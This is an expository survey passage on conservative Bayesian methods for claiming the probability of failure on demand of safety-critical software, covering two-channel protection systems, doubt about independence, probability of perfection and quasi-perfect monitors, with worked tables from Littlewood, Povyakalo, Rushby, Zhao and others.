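In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) started from an informal argument they had seen people use. An expert collects enough evidence to be 99% sure that a component's pfd is below 10⁻⁵. The expert then claims only that the pfd is below 10⁻³, and treats this claim as certain because the bound is a hundred times weaker.

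To check the argument, they supposed that the expert can state only one point of the prior, a confidence of 1 − x that the pfd is at most y. The probability of failure on the next demand is the average of the pfd over the expert's whole distribution. The worst distribution therefore puts all the probability as high as the statement allows. The confidence goes to y and the doubt goes to 1, a system that always fails:

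probability of failure on the next demand ≤ (1 − x) × y + x × 1

Someone who is 90% sure that a pfd is below 0.001 can claim only a bound of 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 = 0.1009. In the informal argument, the bound is 0.01001, ten times the figure that the expert wanted to treat as certain. Believing in a lower pfd with the same confidence would hardly help, because the 1% doubt alone contributes 0.01. To claim 10⁻³ from a belief that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴, the expert would have to be 99.91% sure.

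These bounds are too weak to be useful, but testing improves them quickly. One successful demand rules out a pfd of 1, so the worst distribution changes. Suppose the system handles N demands without a failure, and let M be the resulting probability of failure on the next one. Bayes's theorem weights each possible pfd p by (1 − p)ᴺ, so probability placed at p raises M in proportion to

(p − M) × (1 − p)ᴺ

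This is negative if p is below M, and close to zero if p is so high that the system would almost certainly have failed a test. It is greatest at

z = M + (1 − M) / (N + 1)

which is about 1/N above the claim itself. The worst prior puts the doubt there. It leaves the rest of the probability at y, because the expression rises all the way up to z and y is the highest value that the expert's statement allows for that part.

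Bishop and colleagues give these results for an expert whose stated belief is about a pfd of 0.0005:

| Failure-free demands | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10045 | 0.050475 | 0.010495 |
| 10 | 0.004235 | 0.002307 | 0.000852 |
| 100 | 0.000891 | 0.000689 | 0.000537 |
| 1,000 | 0.000539 | 0.000519 | 0.000504 |

After 100 demands, the expert who was 90% sure can claim less than 0.001, so a version of the informal argument works once there is some test evidence. However, no amount of testing brings the claim below 0.0005, because the worst prior assigns no probability to values below y. Bishop and colleagues think most experts would find this too conservative. An expert could lower the limit by stating a second belief about a much smaller pfd, but people are poor at judging such small probabilities. The researchers expect experts to be more comfortable giving a probability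 that simple software has no faults.

### The argument for 10⁻⁶

The same method suits a two-channel system, where it is hard to state how likely the channels are to fail together. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) took up this problem in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* after talking to engineers involved in licensing a real protection system. The system needed a pfd no worse than 10⁻⁶, and both channels ran on software. The engineers claimed 10⁻⁴ for one channel and 10⁻² for the other, and multiplied the two figures.

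They did not claim that the channels would fail independently. They expected an extensive analysis of how the two designs differed, so they thought any dependence would probably be modest. They also believed that both channel figures were pessimistic enough to more than offset this dependence, so 10⁻⁶ would still be a conservative claim.

Littlewood and Povyakalo object that this argument uses pessimism in the channel figures to offset dependence between the channels, without measuring either. If the channel figures were exact, the system could fail up to 100 times as often as claimed, since pAB can be as high as 10⁻⁴. Whether the pessimism covers the actual dependence depends on how large each is. The argument also includes no measure of confidence in the result.

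Their alternative starts from a belief that an assessor might be able to defend, which is that pAB is at most pA times pB. They call this "not worse than independence" (NWTI), and the assessor's doubt, d, is the probability that it is false. Engineers and regulators had told them things like "I am 90% confident that failures of these channels will be independent", but exact independence is only one of the possible degrees of overlap (one of 1,001 in the earlier example of a million demands). It makes more sense to be 90% sure of a range, and NWTI covers every overlap from none up to independence.

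Butler and Finelli had argued that subjective arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it as an axiom. An assessor who uses NWTI needs a value for d instead of an axiom.

### From doubt to a claim

Assume for now that the assessor knows pA and pB. With probability 1 − d, NWTI is true and pAB is at most pA × pB. With probability d it is false, and then pAB could be as high as the pfd of the better channel. Taking the highest value in each case gives

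probability of system failure on the next demand ≤ pA × pB × (1 − d) + min(pA, pB) × d

With the engineers' figures and a doubt of 10%, this comes to 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁵, or 1.09 × 10⁻⁵, which is about eleven times the figure they wanted to claim. With a doubt of only 1%, the result is still about twice the figure they wanted to claim.

Testing the whole system improves the bound in the same way as for a single component. Write v for pA × pB. After N demands without a system failure, the claim is

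M = [v(1 − v)ᴺ(1 − d) + z(1 − z)ᴺd] / [(1 − v)ᴺ(1 − d) + (1 − z)ᴺd]

The worst prior again has two points, with the confidence at v and the doubt at z. The value of z is either the result of the same formula as before or the better channel's pfd, whichever is smaller.

In Littlewood and Povyakalo's first example, each channel has a pfd of 10⁻³, the doubt is 10% and the system passes 2,000 tests. The worst prior and its update are as follows:

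| pAB | Prior | Chance of 2,000 successes | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.90 | 0.998 | 0.962 |
| 0.00052 | 0.10 | 0.353 | 0.038 |

Averaging over the posterior gives a claim of 2.06 × 10⁻⁵. (The paper has 0.00054 and 0.0365 in the bottom row, which give the same claim to three figures.) Before the tests the claim was about 10⁻⁴, and without any belief about dependence it would have been 10⁻³, the pfd of either channel. About 95% of the remaining claim comes from the bottom row, so its size depends almost entirely on the doubt.

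An assessor who ignored the channels and used only the 2,000 successes could be 99% confident of a pfd below 2.3 × 10⁻³. That confidence bound can't be compared directly with 2.06 × 10⁻⁵, which is an average. The comparable average with a uniform prior is 1/2,002, or about 5 × 10⁻⁴, 24 times the claim based on NWTI.

For longer tests there is a convenient approximation. Once z is below the pfds of both channels, the claim exceeds pA × pB by at most about

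d / (1 − d) × 1 / (2.7 N)

Doubling the number of tests therefore roughly halves the part of the claim that comes from doubt, but no number of tests brings the claim below pA × pB.

The result is conservative only as an average. The table does not justify being 99% sure, or more, that pAB is at most 0.00052. Under another prior that fits the same stated beliefs, the doubt is placed at 0.001, and the probability of that value is still about 1.5% after the tests. Bishop and colleagues give a similar warning about the chance of surviving many future demands, which has its own worst-case prior.

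### How many tests the claim needs

To see what would support a claim of 10⁻⁶, Littlewood and Povyakalo considered channel figures that multiply to 10⁻⁷, ten times better than the claim. These are the numbers of failure-free system tests needed, some of them recalculated here from the formula and rounded:

| Channel pfds | Doubt of 10% | Doubt of 5% | Doubt of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ | 43,667 | 21,100 | 1,055 |
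| 10⁻⁴·⁵ and 10⁻²·⁵ | 43,667 | 18,500 | 0 |
| 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² | 10,642 | 0 | 0 |

A zero means that the prior beliefs support the claim without any system tests. In the top right cell, the claim before testing is 1.099 × 10⁻⁶, slightly above the target, and about a thousand successful tests bring it down to the target. With ten times the doubt, the test must be 41 times as long.

The bottom row needs the fewest tests because one channel is already within a factor of ten of the target. If the other channel added nothing, the system would still have a pfd of 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Povyakalo point out that relying on one very reliable channel goes against the purpose of using two, which is to build a very reliable system from parts of modest reliability. A developer who could show that one channel had a pfd of 10⁻⁵ would have less need for the two-channel argument.

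Whether 43,667 tests are feasible depends on the simulator. That is about nine times as many as the 5,000 demands in the reactor test described earlier, but fewer than the 50,000 proposed during the assessment of the UK EPR, a later reactor design.

### The doubt that a claim permits

A regulator can also use the formula in reverse. Given the channel figures, the number of tests and the claimed system pfd q, how much doubt about NWTI can there be before the claim fails? Setting M equal to q and rearranging gives a balance:

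(1 − d) × (1 − v)ᴺ × (q − v) = d × (1 − z)ᴺ × (z − q)

The left side is how strongly the belief in NWTI pulls the average below q, and the right side is how strongly the doubt pushes it above. Solving for d gives the largest doubt that the claim permits:

d = 1 / [1 + (z − q) / (q − v) × ((1 − z) / (1 − v))ᴺ]

If the product of the channel figures equals the claim, then v equals q and the left side of the balance is zero. The right side is positive for any doubt, so the permitted doubt is zero. The engineers were in this position, since 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² is exactly the 10⁻⁶ they needed. With a doubt of 10%, their claim would fall from 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ after 50,000 successful tests to 1.04 × 10⁻⁶ after a million, but no number of tests would bring it to 10⁻⁶.

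The engineers could reply that their channel figures were pessimistic, but the method can take this into account only if they can justify better figures. If they could justify 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻² for the weaker channel, for example, the product would fall to 10⁻⁷, and after 50,000 tests they could claim 10⁻⁶ with up to 11.3% doubt about independence.

Littlewood and Povyakalo consider one of their cases plausible for a real system, though they say so tentatively. Each channel has a pfd of 10⁻⁴, so independence would give 10⁻⁸, a hundred times better than the claim. The permitted doubt then depends on the length of the test:

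| Failure-free system tests | Permitted doubt for a claim of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 2.6% |
| 50,000 | 12.4% |
| 100,000 | 22.9% |

A figure of 10⁻⁴ is modest for a channel built to safety-critical standards, and separate tests of each channel could support it. The system test of 100,000 demands is long, but an assessor with a uniform prior and no belief about the channels would need about a million successful demands to reach the same average.

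Unequal channels help mainly when there are few tests. With a product of 10⁻⁷ and 10,000 tests, channels of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² permit a doubt of 9.9%, and channels of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ permit only 2.4%. After 100,000 tests the figures are 21.2% and 21.1%. (A summary table in the paper lists only the most unequal pairs, which makes the method look more generous after short tests than it is for similar channels.)

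The algebra works for any value of v below the claim, so the assessor does not have to use the value for independence. With two channels of 10⁻⁴, an assessor could instead state a doubt about whether they fail together at most ten times as often as independent channels would. That sets v to 10⁻⁷, and the permitted doubt after 100,000 tests is 21.1%, only slightly below the 22.9% for NWTI. "At most ten times worse than independence" is a weaker statement and much closer to the "modest dependence" that the engineers had in mind, so it seems a better choice when the channel figures are low enough to allow it.

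### When the channel figures are uncertain

In practice nobody knows pA and pB. If the assessor is certain of an upper limit for each, the method remains safe, because lower pfds can only lower the two values in the worst case. Usually the assessor is only fairly sure of these limits, so Littlewood and Povyakalo suggest applying the single-component method of Bishop and colleagues to each channel, then using the two results as if they were the true pfds.

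This is not always conservative, because the assessor's beliefs about the two channels may be linked. Suppose there is a 95% probability that both channels have a pfd of 10⁻⁴, and a 5% probability that both have a pfd of 10⁻², perhaps because both teams worked from a poor specification. Each channel then has an average pfd of about 6 × 10⁻⁴, and multiplying the averages gives 3.5 × 10⁻⁷. But even if the channels fail independently in both cases, the average of pA × pB is 5 × 10⁻⁶, about 14 times higher. Nearly all of this average comes from the 5% chance that both channels are poor. Allowing for doubt about NWTI does not account for this, because NWTI is true in both cases.

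The update is also a black-box one, so it ignores what each channel did. Littlewood and Povyakalo defend this for systems where one channel normally shuts the plant down first and nobody learns whether the other would have acted. Where testers do record both channels, the records can change the claim a great deal. Take the first example again, with known channel pfds of 10⁻³, a doubt of 10% and 2,000 tests:

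| What the testers record | Worst-case claim |
|---|---|
| No system failure, channels not recorded | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Two failures of each channel, none shared | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| No failure of either channel | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

The last row shows the paradox described earlier for tests without failures. The doubt about NWTI rises from 10% to 45%, although the better conclusion would be that the channel figures were too pessimistic, as the engineers had said of their own figures. Littlewood and Povyakalo acknowledge that the assessor learns nothing from the system tests about the channels' own reliability, and they leave that extension to later work.

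Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, found a similar problem in later conservative methods in which one channel may be perfect. A black-box model can give more optimistic predictions than a clear-box one, even when the tests produce no failures, so a worst case is the worst only within the assessor's chosen model. The update also assumes that tests are independent, and Salako and Zhao later handled doubt about that assumption with the same kind of reasoning.

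### Where a value for the doubt could come from

Everything so far takes d as given. The experts who talked to Littlewood and Povyakalo were willing to put numbers on their confidence, and supported those numbers with detailed knowledge of the architecture and of how the teams had built the channels. This knowledge is relevant, but nobody has shown how to derive a probability from it. An expert who has never learned how often earlier pairs of channels failed together has had no chance to find out whether "90% sure" is too high.

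Records from real systems would help if they listed, for each pair of channels, every demand on which only one channel failed, as well as any common failures. Littlewood and Povyakalo knew of no published data of this kind, although several two-channel systems had long been in use.

Littlewood and Povyakalo's only figure for this doubt came from the programs that Knight and Leveson had tested. A statistical test did not reject "not worse than independence" (NWTI) for 139 of 162 pairs. Littlewood and Povyakalo took the other 23 pairs, or 14.2%, as an estimate of the doubt for a randomly chosen pair, and noted that this compares well with the 23% doubt permitted.

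But failing to reject a statement is weak evidence that it is true, especially when the test had little chance of rejecting it. The 162 pairs match the number of ways to combine the nine programs from one university with the 18 from the other, and Knight and Leveson published the number of shared failures for each of these combinations. They divide as follows:

| Result in a million tests | Pairs |
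|---|---|
| At least one program never failed | 72 |
| Both programs failed, but never together | 54 |
| Failed together, NWTI not rejected | 13 |
| Failed together, NWTI rejected | 23 |

The 72 pairs in the top row could not have had any shared failures. In the next 54, the programs failed so rarely that independence predicts fewer than 0.7 shared failures for every pair, and far fewer for most. Seeing none is unsurprising if NWTI is true, but for most of these pairs it would also be unsurprising if the programs failed together several times as often as independent ones. In total, 126 of the 139 pairs had no shared failures, and the test could not have rejected NWTI for any of them.

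If the estimate leaves out pairs with a program that never failed, NWTI was rejected for 23 of 90, or 26%, which is above the permitted 23%. The observed counts look worse still. All 36 pairs that failed together did so more often than independence predicts, which is 40% of the 90. This last figure is probably too high as an estimate of doubt, because some of the 36 had only one shared failure, which may have been chance. (Programs 3 and 12 had one, and the expected number was 0.98.)

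Nearly two thirds of the 36 pairs failed together more than ten times as often as independence predicts, so on these data the weaker statement about ten times independence would not have removed most of the doubt. Program 20 failed on all 323 tests that program 8 failed, which is the worst case the prior bound allows for.

Students wrote all of these programs, and Littlewood and Povyakalo acknowledge that neither the problem nor the working conditions were comparable to those of a real protection system. The estimate could be too high or too low for a real system. Even if it were accurate, a share of all possible pairs would only be a starting point for judging a particular pair.

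They also suggest using regulatory history to set d. An assessor could calculate the permitted doubt for earlier systems of the same type that regulators had accepted and that had since performed well, then use the smallest value for the new system. They say this might be conservative, because the new system would face a procedure no less strict than the old ones did. But a smaller d makes a claim easier to support, so choosing the smallest value holds the new system only to the standard of the most leniently treated earlier one. If a regulator had ever accepted a claim obtained by simply multiplying the channel figures, d would be zero, and the new assessment would allow for no doubt about independence.

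### Using the method to challenge a claim

Because a value for d is so hard to justify, Littlewood and Povyakalo think the method is most useful for challenging other people's claims. A regulator takes the applicant's channel figures, test record and system claim, and calculates how much doubt about NWTI the claim permits. The applicant must then explain why their doubt is smaller than that. If the regulator finds such a belief unreasonable, it can reject the claim.

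The regulator does not need to know the right value of d for this use. The engineers' original argument would fail because it permits no doubt, and they would have to find a better channel figure or make a weaker system claim. An applicant with two channels of 10⁻⁴ and 50,000 successful tests would have to justify a doubt below 12.4%. Knight and Leveson's programs give values of 14%, 26% or 40%, depending on the counting method, so the applicant would need reasons to expect more diversity from their own two teams.

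If the two sides cannot agree, they can calculate how much the disagreement matters. For the same two channels, the claims would be:

| Doubt about NWTI | Claim before system tests | Claim after 50,000 successes |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 26% | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 40% | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

None of these supports 10⁻⁶. But even the assessor with 40% doubt can claim a pfd 25 times lower than that of either channel alone, provided the channel figures are sound and the tests represent real demands. If a pfd of 5 × 10⁻⁶ were enough for the plant's safety case, the two sides would not need to agree on d.

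## Pairing a reliable channel with one that may be perfect, 2000 to 2018

The doubt about independence is hard to quantify because it concerns how two faulty programs fail together. In a short paper of 2000, *The use of proof in diversity arguments*, Littlewood proposed a way to avoid the question for some systems. If one channel is simple enough, it may contain no dangerous faults, and so share none with the other channel. The idea grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, where a simple hard-wired channel backs up about 100,000 lines of software. Littlewood and Rushby later developed the idea into a full method.

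In the reactor example, program A stays complex, and the assessor accepts that it will fail sometimes. Program B now does very little, and might only compare a few temperatures with fixed limits. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel perfect if it will never fail dangerously, however many demands it receives. Its probability of non-perfection (pnp) is the probability that it contains a fault that could make it fail dangerously.

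A finished program either has such a fault or does not, so the pnp refers to the development process that produced it. Like Eckhardt and Lee, Littlewood and Rushby treat development as a random draw from the programs that the team might write. If one in 100 of those programs would contain a dangerous fault, the pnp is 0.01. The pfd instead measures how likely one particular program is to fail on a random demand.

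### Why these two figures can be multiplied

Suppose for now that the assessor knows both pA and the pnp of channel B. The proof has three steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. The probability of a system failure is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
2. B became perfect or imperfect when the team wrote it, before the plant produced the next demand. Knowing that B is imperfect does not help anyone predict that demand, so the probability that A fails on it is still pA. The two events are independent.
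3. The probability that both are true is therefore the product, which gives

probability of system failure on the next demand ≤ pA × pnp

If pA is 10⁻³ and the pnp is 0.01, the bound is 10⁻⁵. It is conservative because step 1 treats an imperfect B as failing on every demand that A fails.

Step 2 does not work for two pfds, because a demand that makes A fail is probably hard for B too. But whether B contains a fault does not depend on the demand, so A's failure on a hard demand does not change the probability that B contains one.

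In the million-demand example, program A mishandles 1,000 of the demands. There is a 99% chance that program B mishandles none and a 1% chance that it is imperfect, in which case it might mishandle the same 1,000. The finished pair then has a pAB of either zero or 10⁻³, and the bound of 10⁻⁵ is the average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities. The calculation is the same as for doubt about NWTI, with the pnp as the doubt and zero in place of pA × pB, so the product of two pfds is no longer a lower limit on the claim. The chance that the system ever fails is also at most 1%, however many demands it meets.

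### Unwanted trips and monitors

A simple second channel can still trip the reactor when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby give it a separate pnp for this kind of failure, since a program can be perfect in one respect and not in the other. (A program that tripped the reactor constantly would never miss a demand.) The yearly rate of unwanted trips from B is then

fB = pnp for unwanted trips × yearly rate if B is imperfect in this respect

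If an imperfect B would cause an unwanted trip every ten years and this pnp is 0.01, the expected rate is one every 1,000 years. This value of fB goes into the earlier sum for risk per year. Channel A's unwanted trips count in full because nobody claims that A is perfect.

Shutting down is not a safe response for every machine. In an aircraft, one channel may have to keep working throughout the flight while a simple monitor checks that it stays within certain safety limits. If the monitor raises an alarm, other systems ignore the working channel and something else takes over its job. Such a system fails dangerously if the working channel breaks a limit and the monitor misses it. There are no separate demands, so Littlewood and Rushby replace the pfd with a failure rate:

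rate of undetected dangerous failures ≤ failure rate of the working channel × pnp of the monitor + failure rate of shared parts

The last term is needed because the monitor may rely on the same sensors as the channel it checks. Suppose the working channel fails once in 100,000 hours, the shared parts fail dangerously once in a billion hours, and the monitor has a pnp of 0.001. The bound is then 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, about 900 times lower than the working channel's failure rate.

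False alarms come only from the monitor and the parts it shares. If false alarms have serious consequences, Littlewood and Rushby think the monitor may need a pnp as low as 10⁻⁶ for them. A pnp of about 10⁻³ could be enough if tests show that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise a false alarm.

### When the assessor knows neither figure

The proof treats pA and the pnp as known, but an assessor has only beliefs about them. The claim is then the average of pA × pnp over those beliefs. As with two uncertain pfds, this average is higher than the product of the separate averages if the assessor believes that pA and the pnp tend to be high together.

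Suppose an assessor thinks the project probably went well, with pA at 10⁻⁴ and the pnp at 0.01, but allows a 10% chance that it went badly, with pA at 10⁻² and the pnp at 0.5. Then pA averages about 0.0011 and the pnp about 0.059, and the product of these averages is 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. The average of the product is 5 × 10⁻⁴, nearly eight times as high.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that such links can come only from something common to both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement or a shared mechanism. In their view, A's failing more often on hard demands is no reason to doubt B's perfection, because a machine-checked proof covers every demand equally. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, point out, however, that a failure of A may suggest that the whole problem is difficult, and so reduce the assessor's confidence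 in B. This seems right if the pnp is based on how well teams usually do with such problems, but Littlewood and Rushby's argument is more convincing if the pnp is based mainly on a proof.

To allow for the link, Littlewood and Rushby add a third figure, C, the probability that some flaw affects both channels. They assume that with such a flaw A always fails and B is certainly imperfect, so the system always fails. If C covers every reason for a link, the remaining beliefs about A and B are independent and

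probability of system failure on the next demand ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

where PA is the assessor's average for pA, and PB the average for the pnp, if there is no shared flaw. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for PA and 10⁻² for PB as plausible values for a well-designed system. The bound is then about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

C soon limits the claim. With PA and PB both at 10⁻⁴ and C at 10⁻⁵, the product of PA and PB is 10⁻⁸, but the claim is still slightly above 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby chose 10⁻⁵ for C by analogy with the limits that British assessors place on claims for any one system, and they acknowledge that C is very difficult to assess. A value of 10⁻⁵ means being 99.999% sure that no misunderstanding has affected both channels. An assessor who saw a 1% chance of one would have to set C to 0.01, and the claim could be no better than 0.01. Assuming that the system would then fail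 on every demand is very pessimistic, but it does not make a C of 10⁻⁵ easier to justify.

### Claims from separate beliefs

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, avoid the third figure by asking the assessor only for separate beliefs about each channel and assuming the worst possible link between them.

Suppose the assessor is 95% sure that pA is at most 0.001, and 95% sure that the pnp is at most 0.01. Nothing in these statements limits how bad either figure could be in the other 5%, so the worst case sets it to 1. The claim then depends on whether the two doubts arise together:

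| How the two 5% doubts are related | Claim for the next demand |
|---|---|
| Always arise together | 0.050 |
| Unrelated | 0.0030 |
| Never arise together | 0.00056 |

The conservative claim, in the top row, comes almost entirely from the 5% chance that A always fails and B is imperfect. Multiplying the two stated limits gives 0.00001, which is 5,000 times lower. Even when the doubts are unrelated, the claim is 300 times higher than this product, so most of the difference between the product and a safe claim can arise without any link between the doubts.

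The claim improves greatly if the assessor can rule out the worst values. If the same assessor is certain that pA is at most 0.01 and the pnp at most 0.1, the worst case falls from 0.05 to about 0.00006. Tests can make an assessor practically certain of a limit on pA. It is harder to justify certainty that the pnp is at most 0.1, because that limit is a claim about a whole population of programs.

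Complete distributions help even more. In one of Littlewood and Povyakalo's examples, the assessor's average is 0.000476 for pA and 0.00474 for the pnp, and both distributions give very little probability to much higher values. The product of these averages is 2.26 × 10⁻⁶, and the average of pA × pnp cannot exceed 3.75 × 10⁻⁶, however closely the two beliefs are linked. This limit is the square root of the product of the averages of pA² and pnp². A link therefore matters much less when the assessor can show that very bad values are improbable.

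Littlewood and Povyakalo also use this reasoning to quantify the pessimism that engineers rely on when they multiply cautious figures. Adding one standard deviation to each average before multiplying is always enough to cover the link, and gives 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ in the example. The rule applies to multiplying a pfd by a pnp, but does not cover multiplying two pfds.

A confidence bound is easier to obtain than an average. The product of pA and the pnp can exceed 0.00001 only if at least one of the two stated limits is wrong, and the probability of that is at most 10%, or 5% for each limit. The assessor can therefore be at least 90% confident that the product is no more than 0.00001. Littlewood and Rushby summarise the rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts".

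The same beliefs thus support 90% confidence in 0.00001 and a worst-case average of 0.05. The two are consistent because the confidence bound doesn't limit how high the probability of failure could be in the remaining 10%. An assessor who wants to know how often the system will fail on demand needs the average, but 0.05 would be useless for a reactor. The bound is usable if the assessor can carry the 10% doubt through the rest of the plant's safety case, although Littlewood and Povyakalo warn that this may be very difficult when the case is complicated.

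### Evidence that a channel is perfect

The most direct evidence for a small pnp is formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input. They usually use software that checks each step of the proof. Some doubt remains, because the proof may cover the design but not the code that runs, or the checking software may be faulty. Littlewood and Rushby consider a pnp between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but say that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. They require the developer to replace the whole channel if the final tests or analysis reveal any dangerous fault, since the claim of perfection has then failed.

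*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) describes how past experience could support a figure for the pnp. If similar programs contain an average of 0.5 dangerous faults before verification, and the verification method catches 98% of such faults, an average of 0.01 faults will remain. The probability that a program still has at least one fault cannot be higher than this average, so the pnp is at most 0.01. The 98% is the weak point, because nobody can know how many faults the method missed in earlier programs.

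A probability of perfection is particularly useful for systems that must last a long time. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a system that will face 10,000 demands. To be 90% sure that it never fails, an assessor needs either a pfd of about 10⁻⁵ or a 90% probability that the system is perfect. Only the second is still enough if the system faces a million demands. The probability of perfection also remains valid in another plant where the same kinds of demand occur with different frequencies, because a program that handles every demand correctly has a pfd of zero under any operational profile.

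They do not expect users or regulators to accept such a claim on its own, since the program might be very unreliable in the other 10% of cases. Tests reduce this risk quickly. Suppose the program has a 90% probability of perfection and passes 1,000 tests. With the worst prior that fits this belief, the chance of a failure in the next 100 demands is about 0.4%. With a uniform prior and no belief in perfection, it would be about 9%.

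Passing tests does much less to raise the probability of perfection. A perfect program will pass every test, but a program with a pfd of 10⁻¹² very probably will too. If the assessor has given no reason to exclude such tiny pfds, the worst prior puts all the probability of imperfection on them. Zhao and colleagues had found in earlier work that confidence in perfection might then not increase, even after infinitely many successful tests.

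The record of earlier products offers another source of evidence. Developers often argue that a new system is trustworthy because they built similar ones in the same way and those have worked well. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, turn this argument into a calculation. A development process produces perfect programs with some unknown probability. In their simplest illustration, every imperfect program has a pfd of 0.001. The assessor starts with a 5% doubt that the probability of perfection is at least 0.9, and a 10% doubt that it is at least 0.99. Every earlier product then runs without a failure:

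| Earlier products | Demands on each | Doubt that the pnp is at most 0.1 | Doubt that the pnp is at most 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.05% | 5.3% |

Running each product for longer adds almost nothing, because after 10,000 successes a product is already nearly certain to be perfect if the only alternative is a pfd of 0.001. Adding more products helps much more. A process that produces a faulty program one time in ten has a 35% chance of producing ten perfect ones in a row, but only a 0.5% chance of producing 50. In the last column, even 50 products only halve the doubt about a pnp of 0.01, the value in Littlewood and Rushby's example, and few developers will have built 50 similar safety systems.

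Zhao and colleagues call this illustration unrealistic, and its main assumption is generous. If imperfect programs had a pfd of one in a million, ten products with 10,000 demands each would reduce the first doubt only from 5% to 4.96%. The assessor must also judge that the earlier products were similar enough to count.

### Nearly perfect channels

Since no record of successes can distinguish a perfect program from one that almost never fails, Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2017 that an assessor need not try. They call a channel quasi-perfect if its pfd is at most some very small value ε. Let u be the probability that B is not quasi-perfect. If B is quasi-perfect, the system fails with a probability of at most ε, because it can never do worse than B. If B is not, the earlier proof applies as before. Together these give

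probability of system failure on the next demand ≤ ε × (1 − u) + pA × u

Setting ε to zero gives Littlewood and Rushby's bound again. In one of the paper's examples, ε is 10⁻⁷, and the assessor is 95% sure that pA is at most 10⁻⁵ and 95% sure that u is at most 0.01. Multiplying the claims and adding the two 5% doubts gives at least 90% confidence that the system pfd is below 1.99 × 10⁻⁷. With the same numbers, a claim of true perfection would give 10⁻⁷, so allowing for a tiny pfd roughly doubles the bound.

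Zhao and colleagues suggest choosing ε from the system's expected life. A reactor with two demands a year would have 100 demands over 50 years, and a channel with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ would have a 99% chance of handling them all. However, setting ε to 10⁻⁴ would be too large for a strict system claim, because the bound cannot be lower than the smaller of ε and pA.

They also compared the two approaches after B has passed a long test. In this example ε is 10⁻⁶, and the assessor is 95% sure of each of three statements: pA is below 10⁻⁴; at least 90% of the programs that the process might produce are perfect; and at least 7.4% have a pfd above 0.0014. The third statement helps the claim because tests easily expose programs that poor, leaving at most 2.6% that are imperfect but good enough to pass a long test. The system bounds below hold with at least 85% confidence.

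| Failure-free tests of B | Limit on the pnp | System pfd, from perfection | Limit on u | System pfd, from quasi-perfection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.047 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.047 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100,000 | 0.028 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.025 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 million | 0.028 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0000013 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The limit on the pnp stops improving because the worst case includes imperfect programs with pfds too small for any test to reveal. The limit on u keeps falling because ten million tests would expose nearly every program with a pfd above one in a million. Zhao and colleagues suggest that quasi-perfection helps when the number of tests exceeds 1/ε (a million here), but in this example it gives the better claim from roughly 450,000 tests onward.

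After ten million failure-free tests, however, the assessor hardly needs the quasi-perfect claim. Those tests alone would support 99% confidence that B has a pfd below 4.6 × 10⁻⁷, and the system cannot be worse than B. This claim is stronger than the one in the bottom row and requires no belief about perfection. Quasi-perfection seems more useful where the evidence comes from earlier products. Strigini and Povyakalo had similarly argued that a long and successful record can show that a product's pfd is zero or close to it, but not which of the two.

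A reviewer of the 2017 paper doubted that these methods would be any more usable than earlier ones, because an assessor who would not state a full prior, knowing the legal consequences of a mistake, might be just as unwilling to state one or two points of it. Zhao and colleagues reply that a few points are much easier to justify than a joint distribution. They add that if the assessor cannot justify even those, the safe and honest course is to make no such claim.

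### When the specification is wrong

A program can meet its specification exactly and still do the wrong thing, which is the most obvious objection to a claim of perfection. Littlewood and Rushby describe a case from 12 May 1997, when an Airbus A300 flying as American Airlines Flight 903 stalled repeatedly. A monitor checked whether the data on one of the aircraft's data connections were believable, and rejected any roll rate above 40 degrees per second. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor reported a fault. An automatic reset followed, and the pilots' main displays went blank for a time while they were trying to recover. The monitor had worked as specified, so proving it correct against its specification would not have revealed the problem.

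Littlewood and Rushby reply that they judge perfection against the critical properties in the safety case, such as "the reactor shuts down before the fuel overheats", rather than the program's detailed requirements. This is why they chose the word "perfect" instead of "correct". Program B is imperfect if a mistaken specification causes it to leave the reactor running on some demand, even if its proof has no errors.

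This keeps the product bound valid, but the assessor must now include the chance of a wrong specification in the pnp. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the proof is unsound and one in 50 that the specification misses a dangerous case, the pnp is about 0.02, and a better proof would hardly change it. If the same mistake could have misled the team that built A, its probability belongs in C, where it weakens the claim far more. But critical properties are few and short, so engineers can examine them more thoroughly than hundreds of pages of requirements.

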